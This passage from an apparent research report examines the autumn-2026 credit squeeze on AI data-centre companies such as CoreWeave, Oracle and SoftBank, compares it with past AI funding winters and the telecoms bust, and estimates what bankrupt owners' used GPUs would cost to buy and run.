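At 18%, investors were treating a default as likely, and the price of insurance against it implied a more than 70% chance of default within five years.

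These yields show what a new unsecured bond would cost CoreWeave. The interest on bonds it has already sold doesn't change, and its average cost of debt was still 7.9% at the end of September, but it has to keep borrowing to keep growing. Analysts expect it to use more than $27 billion of cash in 2027, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). Borrowing that much at 18% would cost $4.9 billion a year in interest, compared with $1.9 billion at 7%.

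### Oracle and SoftBank

Oracle is much larger than CoreWeave, but its debts worried investors too. In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above junk (Stanciuc 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). Some investors are not allowed to hold junk bonds, so another cut would force them to sell their Oracle bonds.

In September, Oracle tried to put off lease payments on a delayed data centre in New Mexico by sending the developer a force majeure notice, which reserves the right to delay payment because of events outside Oracle's control. Oracle said the project was still on schedule. Its bonds due in 2055 fell to 77 cents on the dollar (Peck, 2026, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*). About 20 banks had lent $18 billion for the site, relying on Oracle's promise to rent it, and those loans soon looked risky too.

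Oracle could still borrow, though. On November 2 the rating agency Moody's kept Oracle's credit rating two steps above junk and gave the same rating to $10 billion of bonds the company planned to sell, but warned that the rating might fall, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026).

By July, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company and one of OpenAI's main shareholders, had cut a planned loan secured on its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders found it hard to value a private company. In October, SoftBank's energy and data-centre business, SB Energy, put its share sale on hold. SB Energy needs $174 billion to fulfil its contracts and has not yet finished a data centre, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026).

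### Many loans, few customers

These companies borrow from different lenders for different buildings, but they depend on the same few customers, so trouble can spread from one company to another, a process called contagion.

CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% on October 14 after a chart of the yield on one of its bond issues, worth $1.25 billion, spread on social media. Three smaller data-centre companies lost more than 10% each and Oracle lost 8.8% (Deutscher, 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*). Among suppliers, Dell fell 11.3% and the chipmaker AMD fell 5.7%.

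Contagion between loans could do more lasting damage than a fall in share prices, which can reverse within days. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) shows how much debt relies on Meta. A separate company borrowed about $27 billion to build Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, and another borrowed about $12.5 billion for a site in Texas. CoreWeave has an $8.5 billion loan, reportedly secured on Meta contracts, and borrowed another $4.35 billion in December. These four debts total about $52 billion.

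Suppose Meta announced that it needed less computing power than it had planned. Even if it kept paying every bill, investors would think it less likely to renew its leases. All four debts would then lose value at once, even though different funds, banks and insurers hold them. After losing money on several supposedly separate investments, those lenders would be less willing to finance the next data centre, even one for a different customer.

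S&P already treats these debts as tied to Meta, and it gave the Louisiana and Texas projects a negative outlook along with the company. Hyperion is expected to have only $1.12 of cash for every $1 due to its lenders, so an 11% shortfall would leave it unable to pay them in full. Meta can leave the lease every four years, but it has promised to make up part of the loss if the site then sells for less than an agreed price.

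A similar group of debts depends on OpenAI, a much weaker customer. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted business, and S&P named it a key credit risk for Oracle, as 董 reports in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. OpenAI also accounts for most of SB Energy's $430 billion of contracted revenue. If OpenAI cut back, Oracle would have data centres with no tenant. S&P noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use much of their spare capacity themselves, though OpenAI's failure would hurt them badly too.

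Lenders already finance a smaller share of equipment for some customers than for others. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that one of the company's loans covers 90% of the cost of equipment for one class of contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% for another, reportedly OpenAI's. To install $10 billion of chips, CoreWeave would need $1 billion of its own money for Microsoft and $2.5 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's chips are therefore harder to finance when CoreWeave's own credit is poor.

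Nvidia has tried to reassure lenders by promising to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032 and guaranteeing up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data centre in Ohio for OpenAI. These promises would be valuable if one customer failed, but worth less in a general slump, when Nvidia's own sales would be falling. By mid-November, Nvidia had lost nearly $2 trillion of market value in six weeks, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) describes the same weakness in the insurance policies and staged payments around data centres, where one missing piece can leave several backers with losses.

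### OpenAI's smaller funding round

The fall in AI stocks also affected investors in private companies. OpenAI had sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In October it cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion and then the target to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). Forlini reports that it was still struggling to raise that much in early December.

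The missing $10 billion would cover less than three months of OpenAI's losses at the 2026 rate, so the shortfall doesn't threaten the company while its reserve lasts. The reason for the shortfall is more worrying. OpenAI now expects to use more cash this year than it had forecast, and it is raising money just as its revenue has stopped growing.

Some investors did come forward. The largest are likely to be from the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI would also get an option to rent new computing capacity. Several American venture capital firms also planned to invest. OpenAI had to accept a lower price and a smaller sum, but it could still sell shares.

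### Did the squeeze delay anything?

No training run or model release is known to have been delayed for lack of money. Mills lists shelved share sales and risky loans among the damage, but no delayed models. OpenAI and Google released new frontier models that autumn, and Amazon released an open-weight one in December.

Data centres were late, but mostly for reasons other than the loss of backers. Parekh cites the data firm RegLayer's count of at least 47 large American projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked during 2026. Many communities were trying to restrict construction, and some regulators refused grid connections to projects that did not bring their own power. Oracle's New Mexico project fell behind after the state land commissioner rejected part of its plans. Microsoft reportedly pulled out of a site near London that may not get enough electricity until the 2030s.

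A shortage of money has probably delayed some projects too. One data-centre executive told the Financial Times that financing had become much harder, and Firmus, an Nvidia-backed neocloud, gave up a planned share sale. But it isn't yet clear which buildings will be late or smaller as a result. Construction sped up at CoreWeave, which spent $14.5 billion on capital assets in the third quarter, nearly as much as in the whole first half of the year.

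It would be too early to see much effect from lost funding anyway, because a model released in November 2026 ran on chips paid for months or years earlier. If a lender refuses a loan now, it affects a data centre that would have opened in 2027 or 2028. Anthropic, for example, is exposed to this risk through the neocloud Nscale, which had about 25,000 advanced chips online in August and plans for nearly 500,000. Anthropic can end its $45 billion contract if a major Nscale site in West Virginia is late, but it would then have to find the compute elsewhere.

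### Less money, or money in different hands?

The squeeze matters much less for AI progress if lenders and investors only moved their money from weaker companies to stronger ones, because someone still buys the chips and a different developer may train the next frontier model. If total funding falls, the industry can buy fewer chips.

Total AI-related debt issuance for the year does not seem to have fallen. Minevich cites a Morgan Stanley forecast, published in November, of nearly $570 billion in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. Subtracting the $236 billion issued by the end of May leaves about $334 billion for the other seven months, or $48 billion a month, almost the same pace as in the first five. The forecast could be wrong, and the very large June figure raises the average. Still, Morgan Stanley evidently did not expect September's low to last, and Schmedders describes bond prices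 falling later in the autumn because companies were selling so much new debt.

Lenders had become choosier about borrowers. The Meta-backed loan that CoreWeave completed in early December attracted more than $10 billion of orders, according to 金融界, though EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) puts it at more than $8 billion. Either way, orders were about twice the amount on offer. The chips serve as security, and CoreWeave repays the loan in instalments instead of all at the end. CoreWeave's ordinary bonds recovered a little that week, to 79 cents on the dollar from a low of 72.

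The figures for share sales are harder to interpret. Minevich cites a tracker that shows AI funding falling from $239 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $103 billion in the third. The fall may not reflect a broad decline, because a few enormous rounds can dominate any one quarter, and the tracker's methods are unclear. Anthropic's share sale in November alone raised almost four-fifths as much as the third-quarter total. Some of the money that OpenAI failed to raise may have gone to Anthropic, because the two companies appeal to similar investors and OpenAI had hoped to finish its round before Anthropic's sale.

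The hyperscalers also kept to their plans to nearly double capital spending in 2026. Lenders turned away from the weakest companies that autumn while the richest kept spending, so it was a much milder test than losing two or three hyperscalers would be.

It also made the richest companies more important. A neocloud that could once borrow on its own reputation now needs a contract with Meta or Microsoft to get a good rate. These loans keep construction going, but they make even more of it depend on the spending plans of the same few customers.

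## What did the funding cuts of the 1970s and 1980s do to AI research?

The largest funders kept paying through the squeeze of autumn 2026, but earlier AI researchers had several times lost their main funder, usually a government agency. The standard history groups these losses into two "AI winters", periods when funding for AI and interest in it collapsed. The first supposedly ran from about 1974 to 1980, after an early warning in 1966, and the second began around 1987.

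### Machine translation after 1966

During the Cold War, American agencies paid researchers to build programs that would translate Russian scientific papers into English. By 1965 they had spent $19.8 million, according to an appendix to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966). The Department of Defense supplied $11.9 million of this, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. The Air Force alone accounted for almost half.

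The same three agencies had asked a panel of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to review the field. ALPAC found that the government already had more translators than it needed and that machine output was slow to read and expensive to correct. It saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation.

*ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) recounts that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. Hutchins thinks the research had actually cost $12 million to $13 million, because much of the Air Force's money probably went on computer equipment. Wayne State University's project continued until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975, and the German company Siemens revived the Texas project in 1978. Other projects had already stopped, including Georgetown University's, which received no money after 1963. Progress continued in Europe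 and Japan.

The committee wanted some research on language to continue. Its chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. That was probably more than the three agencies had been spending on translation in an average year. But the report damaged machine translation's reputation as well as its budget. Hutchins writes that researchers kept quiet about an interest in it for years afterwards. This must have made it harder to find new backers.

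### Britain after the Lighthill report

British AI researchers depended heavily on the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university research according to *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* by the AI pioneer John McCarthy. The two main groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex, and the Edinburgh group was pressing for an American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion.

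The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973) contains Lighthill's survey and other scientists' replies. Lighthill approved of using computers to automate industrial tasks and to model the brain. He was much more critical of research meant to connect the two, especially work on building general-purpose robots.

The council may have wanted a critical report. Agar (2020) shows in *What is science for?* that it steered Lighthill beforehand. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further, arguing in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. If he is right, the council had decided to cut the laboratory's funding before Lighthill made his criticisms.

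British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, according to an introduction that archivists later added to the Lighthill report. Research continued, but there was no further attempt at a large programme until 1982, when a review led to AI's inclusion in the £350 million Alvey Programme for computing. The reviewers recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that it had been short of both. In the same year, Lighthill claimed that AI at Edinburgh had flourished since his report, though he was not a neutral judge.

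Some researchers left Britain. Geoffrey Hinton, who had trained in AI at Edinburgh, struggled to find funding and moved to the United States. He later led the revival of neural networks, the technology behind today's frontier models.

### The American defence agency changes course

The biggest funder was the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Haigh notes that in the 1960s it reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. Its managers gave money to people they knew and asked for few specific results.

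In 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA then demanded more reports and more practical results. The Lighthill report also prompted the Pentagon to set up its own review of AI, after which DARPA moved money out of robotics. This hurt SRI, a Californian research institute that had committed heavily to robotics. The AI researcher Saul Amarel, however, thought the Lighthill report had no effect in the United States.

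The clearest American loss was in speech recognition. In 1971, DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech, and intended to fund five more years. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon University, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target of a 1,000-word vocabulary and may have exceeded it. But nobody had fully settled in advance how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure.

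DARPA ended its speech recognition program in 1976 without funding the second five years, which would have cost another $15 million at the same rate. It did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984. Companies, including IBM, continued the research in the meantime.

### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh argues that the supposed AI winter of the 1970s was a time of steady growth. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. It grew about 23% a year from 1973 to mid-1978, which should have been the worst of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

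Other evidence supports this. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and books mentioned artificial intelligence more and more often during the decade. In 1979, American researchers were confident enough to found their own national association.

These figures measure interest in AI, which could have grown while laboratories were losing money. Haigh gives no funding totals to compare with the SIGART membership numbers, and he accepts that people at the most prominent laboratories may have suffered.

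However, the funding evidence also supports him, at least for the United States. The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much" as the agency tightened its conditions. Those universities were the ones most exposed to DARPA, so a general collapse should have shown up there.

Machine translation, speech, robotics and British AI lost funding while the field as a whole expanded. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) repeats the common but misleading story of a general bust in the 1970s. That decade is also a poor guide to what happens when a whole field loses its funding, because AI as a whole kept its funding.

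### The boom and bust of the 1980s

The second winter followed a much larger boom. Companies had become excited about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosing infections. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer suited to AI. Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that other governments feared falling behind and increased their own spending.

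In 1983, DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. The table shows the funding that followed, in millions of dollars, using the National Research Council's figures. The Strategic Computing column is the difference between the Council's totals with and without the programme.

| Year | Strategic Computing | Other federal AI research | Total | DARPA's share of total |
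|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 49 | 57 | 106 | 73% |
| 1985 | 63 | 94 | 157 | 71% |
| 1986 | 116 | 136 | 252 | 71% |
| 1987 | 92 | 165 | 257 | 70% |
| 1988 | 115 | 159 | 274 | 68% |

One agency, DARPA, supplied about 70% of federal money for AI. About 60% of the funds from its Strategic Computing program went to industry, which meant many companies depended on DARPA too.

DARPA had promised Congress that the program would produce military applications, including a self-driving land vehicle, but most of them disappointed. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its attention to high-performance computing for problems such as weather modelling. Speech recognition, however, made good progress, and DARPA kept funding it well into the 1990s.

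The federal funding cuts of the second AI winter were substantial, but gradual and incomplete. The winter is usually dated from 1987, but total federal AI funding was still rising in 1988. Strategic Computing's AI spending dropped by a fifth in 1987 and recovered the next year. The later decline is harder to measure because DARPA spread AI across other programmes. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million a year in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, but a separate applied programme for intelligent systems and software received about $60 million in 1995.

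### Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation

Private companies lost their customers much faster. Two MIT spin-offs, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the main programming language for AI. Their customers were mostly research laboratories, defence contractors and companies developing expert systems. The market collapsed in 1987, when general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could do the same work for less.

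Losing the Lisp machines did little direct harm to AI, since programmers could move to cheaper computers. Disappointment with expert systems did more harm. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes their failure to the need for special hardware, but demand fell short of expectations even though they soon ran on ordinary computers too.

Haigh argues, more convincingly, that the systems cost too much to maintain. The computer maker DEC said two of its expert systems saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff looking after such systems. Few companies could afford that. Companies that had found a good use for expert systems often kept them, sometimes under another name. By the late 1990s, more than 12,000 were in use and the North American market was worth about $250 million a year, according to a review cited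 by the National Research Council.

Japan's Fifth Generation project is a different case because the ministry funded it for the full ten years, at a cost of more than $400 million. The main project ended in 1992. A single research institute in Tokyo ran it, with staff on loan from the big Japanese computer companies. The institute built working parallel computers, but the companies had little use for them, and ordinary computers were improving quickly. The government gave the software away, and the engineers returned to their employers.

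Japan therefore lost a specialised line of research more than its ability to do AI. American and European researchers also lost one of their best arguments for more public money, because the project's failure ended fears of a Japanese lead.

### How long recovery took

Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. That recovery took about 25 years, compared with about eight for DARPA's speech programme and nearly ten for British AI. Startups found it hard to raise money, and scarcer grants left fewer places for graduate students and young researchers.

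Established professors mostly kept their jobs, however, and universities went on teaching AI. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Conference attendance may exaggerate the American decline, because researchers in subjects such as computer vision increasingly held their own meetings and avoided the AI label.

### What continued on small budgets

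Neural networks had fallen out of favour well before the second winter. They learn by adjusting numerical weights on the connections between simple units. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with one layer of adjustable weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers removed that limit, but researchers then needed a method for adjusting the weights in the middle.

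Backpropagation solved this problem. It starts from the error in the network's output and calculates, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed to it. The program then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over many examples. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in a 1986 paper, at the height of the expert-systems boom. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and most of the later work was also done outside the leading American AI departments.

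Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defence. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which supports small groups of scientists at different universities, helped fund him there. In 2004 it started a neural network programme under his leadership, when few other funders were interested. In 2009, Hinton and two students took only months to match a speech recognition system that Microsoft had developed over a decade. In 2012, he and two other students won a major image recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network that started the current AI boom.

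Industry supported some of this research too. Bell Labs began training neural networks to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, and by 1996 its technology was in commercial cheque-reading machines.

Speech recognition followed a similar path. James and Janet Baker had built a system at Carnegie Mellon that used statistics to guess which words were likely to follow one another, while most of their colleagues tried to give computers knowledge of grammar and meaning. They joined IBM in 1975, just before DARPA ended its speech programme. Fred Jelinek's group there was training statistical models on large collections of text, including 100 million words of legal documents from IBM's antitrust cases. The Bakers founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and funded it through custom projects, product sales and, from 1986, DARPA contracts. In 1997 the company released a dictation program that could recognise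 continuous speech on a home computer.

Haigh thinks that the loss of faith in expert systems made room for new ideas, but that doesn't establish that lean years are good for research overall. Historians remember neural networks and statistical speech recognition because they eventually worked, and there is no record of every promising project that ended when a student couldn't get a grant. Research that survived also progressed slowly, with AlexNet arriving 26 years after the backpropagation paper.

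More grants would not have prevented all of that delay, because computers were too slow. In 1984, IBM's speech system had to run overnight on a mainframe to transcribe a single sentence. Both methods became practical largely because computing got cheaper and training data became easier to collect.

### Why a cut today would be different

AI research at the time depended more on people than on machines. McCarthy and Minsky started MIT's AI project in the late 1950s with a room, two programmers, a secretary, a keypunch machine and some graduate students. Some groups needed expensive computers but could often share them with other departments. A professor who lost a grant could keep a university salary and continue working with a few students.

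A frontier developer that loses its funding can keep its ideas, but it can't pay for the thousands of chips needed to train a large model. Federal spending on AI research in 1988 was about $750 million in today's money. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every week in the third quarter of 2026. Today's university researchers could still develop new methods, but they would have far too little compute to test them at frontier scale.

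AI also had little revenue in those decades. Haigh thinks this may be the main reason the field was so vulnerable to government decisions, since researchers had few products that could attract other sponsors. Developers such as Anthropic now have customers whose payments could replace some of the money lost if a backer withdrew. But commercial income does not protect research from a slump in demand. Senator notes in *Implications for AI Research* that past busts affected research funding as well as commercial investment.

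Progress in computing also depends more on AI spending than it once did. During the second winter, businesses and households kept buying computers for other purposes, so chipmakers kept improving them regardless of what happened to AI. AlexNet ran on graphics chips developed for video games. Nvidia now depends on AI for most of its sales, and a collapse in AI spending would leave it with much less money to develop better chips. After a deep cut today, researchers could wait much longer for cheaper computing than they did in the 1990s.

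## What is left when the owners of new infrastructure go bankrupt?

A collapse in AI spending might delay better chips, but it would not destroy the ones already running. When the owner of a data centre goes bankrupt, its lenders usually sell the site or rent it out. A buyer who pays much less than the original cost can charge customers less. Telecoms companies went through this on a huge scale between 2000 and 2002.

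### The telecoms bust

Companies spent more than $500 billion on fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks in the five years after Congress opened American telecoms to more competition in 1996, according to *The Telecommunications Crash* (Litan, 2002). They borrowed heavily to do it. *Washington Monthly* put the industry's debt at $700 billion and reported that analysts expected companies to default on as much as a fifth of it.

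The builders were counting on internet traffic doubling every three or four months. Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic grows eightfold if it doubles every year and 512-fold if it doubles every four months.

By late 2002, carriers were using no more than 2% of North America's long-distance capacity. That figure overstates the waste. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains that most of the money went on digging and rights of way, so it made sense to put plenty of cheap spare fibre in every trench. Even so, the carriers had far more capacity than they could sell.

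Litan explains that prices then collapsed because a network costs a lot to build but very little to use. A carrier with spare capacity therefore gains from almost any sale, even at a price too low to repay its lenders. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001 (Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*). The price of sending data between New York and London dropped sixfold in a single year (Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber-optic firms?*). PSINet, 360networks, Global Crossing and WorldCom all went bankrupt. Shareholders in the industry lost about $2 trillion, and half a million people lost their jobs.

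Buyers got the networks for a few cents on the dollar. The figures below come from the Australian consultancy Caslon and, for Tyco, from the Indian newspaper Business Standard and Le Maistre's *VSNL Buys Tyco's Subsea Network*.

| Network | Cost or earlier value | Sale price | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360networks' transatlantic cable | $850 million | $18 million | 2% |
| Global Crossing | $10 billion | $250 million | 2.5% |
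| Qwest's part of KPNQwest | $1.3 billion | about $50 million | 4% |
| Tyco's undersea network | almost $2.5 billion | $130 million | 5% |

The shares are rough because some of the earlier values are construction costs and others are valuations. The Global Crossing payment bought only a controlling stake, and Tyco sold its network without going bankrupt. Still, losses of 95% or more were evidently common.

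The new owners kept the networks running. Some were established carriers, such as Level 3, which bought assets from failed competitors (TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*). Others were new to the business or the region, such as Cogent, a young American company that bought PSINet's American customers and network for $10 million (Light Reading's *Washington court OKs Cogent Communications' acquisition of PSINet's US assets*).

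Cheap capacity eventually helped new services. When Litan wrote in December 2002, only about 8% of American households had broadband, and video on demand had yet to arrive. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) estimates that demand took about a decade to absorb the spare fibre. With traffic doubling every year, a network at 2% of capacity would fill in less than six years. Absorbing the spare fibre took longer partly because better equipment kept increasing the amount of data each fibre could carry.

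British railways had a similar history. At the height of the 1840s boom, railway investment reached 7% of GDP and half of all investment in the economy, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. Odlyzko says the boom was a disaster for investors but gave the country a very useful national network. Hardly any lines went unused, he says in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, because they earned enough to cover their running costs.

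The railways stayed open throughout, but raising money for more lines was harder. According to *Railway mania of the 1860s*, by 1860 everybody wanted railways but nobody wanted to invest in them. Expansion depended on investors regaining confidence, and another boom, from 1862 to 1866, paid for most of the growth from about 10,000 miles of track to 15,000 by 1870.

### Which parts of a data centre last

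Fibre and railway lines last for decades, so they could wait for demand to return. Only some parts of a data centre last that long. Its connection to the electricity grid can, and so can the building if it gets new cooling and wiring. Servers and chips have much shorter lives. Companies write off servers over five or six years in their accounts, and cloud providers typically retire AI chips after seven to nine years.

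Most of the money goes into the short-lived parts. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the cost of an Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of the server, network and storage, at $40,000. Renting space for it costs $0.36 for each hour of use, or about $13,000 over six years. So roughly three-quarters of the spending is on equipment that will be obsolete within a decade. If demand for AI took as long to recover as demand for bandwidth did, a buyer would be left with power lines and buildings full of old machines.

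In *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, Feeley (2026) expects that when weak data-centre companies restructure their debts, most of the recoverable value will be in sites that already have power. He thinks the buyers will be companies with good credit that own their power supply. If he is right, bankruptcies would leave even fewer companies owning AI compute.

Shane Greenstein, a Harvard economist interviewed by Transformer, doubts that AI data centres would be much use for anything but AI, because their chips are poor at general computing and many of the sites are far from users, where land and power are cheap. Distance matters less than he suggests, at least for chatbots. One reader replied that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took roughly half a second to begin an answer. Greenstein is right about the chips, but that would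 only matter if people stopped wanting AI. If funding shrank, a new owner could use the chips for the same work as the old one.

### How long the chips stay useful

Chips rarely wear out before their owners replace them. Google shut down its last Nvidia P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight. The case for much shorter lives rests largely on two pieces of evidence. The first is an estimate of one to three years that an unnamed Google architect gave in 2024. The second is a failure rate of about 9% a year, which *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) takes from Meta's report on training Llama 3.

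Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions to its work, many of which need only a restart. At an American university computing centre, operators replaced six of 1,056 Nvidia chips, a rate of 0.36% a year for A100s and 0.82% for H100s. The sample is small and covers less than five months for the H100s. But even if 9% of chips failed every year, more than 60% would still be working after five years.

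The public argument has mostly been about accounting. Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, as a yearly charge called depreciation. If they assume a longer life, the charge is smaller and profits look higher. The investor Michael Burry says that hyperscalers will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) does not find the hyperscalers' assumptions unreasonable. However, Amazon cut the expected life of some servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development, after a $920 million charge for retiring other equipment early (Dubach, 2026, *AI Capex Arms Race*).

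Burry could be right about profits but wrong about how long the chips stay in use. An old chip remains useful as long as its rent exceeds the cost of running it. Rents for the H100, which went on sale in 2022, fell steeply for two years and then partly recovered. The September and October figures are from *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) and *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026), and the rest are from Zeoli.

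| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | more than $8.00 | Market |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | Trading platform |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed deals |

The prices are not all of the same kind, and advertised rents in October were higher, with a median of $3.53. Rents recovered because companies that couldn't get enough new chips rented older ones. CoreWeave signed a contract running into 2029 for A100s, which date from 2020 (Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*). Open-weight models are another use for old chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that the cheapest suitable one completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable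 closed model costs.

All this evidence comes from a period of shortage, but a bust would bring a glut. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, of which only $0.05 is electricity, and uses the same total for an H100. If H100 rents fell by 85%, as the price of that telephone line did, they would drop from $2.74 to $0.41 and barely cover the running cost. A100 rents, now between $1.02 and $1.58, would fall to $0.24 or less, which is below the running cost. A glut as bad as the telecoms one would therefore force owners to switch off many of these older chips, whereas spare fibre could be left in the ground at almost no cost.

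Buyers who arrived late in the boom would be the most likely to fail. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and paid for itself in about 17 months. At the October 2025 contract rate, a $40,000 chip would have earned about $8,000 a year and taken five years to pay for itself.

Slower growth would also make surviving companies look less profitable. Most record the same depreciation on a chip every year, even though the chip earns most of its money early. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 31% of the cash a fleet of chips generates while the fleet is growing by 50% a year, and 40% once it stops growing. A company that cut its orders would therefore report thinner margins a few years later even if it kept all its chips and customers, which could make lenders even more nervous.

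### Buying a bankrupt company's chips

Suppose a company fails with 50,000 H100s that originally cost $40,000 each, including servers and networking. A buyer pays 20% of that, $8,000 a chip or $400 million in total, and keeps them where they are. It uses each chip for another three years, for 6,132 hours a year (70% of the time). Power and space cost $0.40 per chip per hour of use, and a staff of 100 at $300,000 each, or $30 million a year, would add about $0.10.

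cost per chip-hour = price paid ÷ (3 × 6,132) + $0.40 + $0.10

The result is $0.93. H100s use more electricity than A100s, but doubling the power bill would add only five cents. Interest on the purchase would add more if the buyer had to borrow.

The next table gives the cost at other purchase prices. It also shows the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which takes about 110 million chip-hours at the 25% utilisation assumed earlier.

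| How the developer gets the chips | Cost per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Rents at the October 2026 price | $2.74 | $300 million |
| Buys at 50% of original cost | $1.59 | $175 million |
| Buys at 20% | $0.93 | $102 million |
| Buys at 5% | $0.61 | $67 million |

Cutting the purchase price from 20% to 5% lowers the hourly cost by only another third, because the buyer still has to pay $0.50 an hour for power, space and staff. Chips are also unlikely to sell for as little as 20% while demand is strong. At October's rents, an $8,000 H100 would earn back its price in seven months, so rival buyers would bid more. The price would fall to 20% only if buyers expected rents to drop by two-thirds, to around $0.93 an hour, and developers could then rent chips cheaply instead of buying them.

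Asking prices in autumn 2026 showed no sign of such a collapse. In October, a dealer listed 9,600 used A100s on eBay, with processors and racks, for $59.7 million (Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*). That is about $6,200 per A100, a chip two years older than the H100, though the dealer may not have found a buyer at that price.

A well-funded startup could afford the cluster in this example. Buying it and running it for three years would cost about $860 million, and Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023. The startup would get 920 million chip-hours, which would cost $2.5 billion at October's rents. If its final training run used 12% of those hours, matching final training's share of research spending at Z.ai, the startup could do one run of 10²⁶ operations and the experiments leading up to it.

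That would not put the startup at the frontier. OpenAI may be spending about $2.5 billion on final runs in 2026, enough for eight runs of that size at October's rents. A run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy all 50,000 chips for two and a half years. To finish in three months, a developer would need 500,000 chips connected in one place. Those chips would cost $4 billion even at 20% of their original price. Anthropic, OpenAI and the hyperscalers could pay that, but few startups could.

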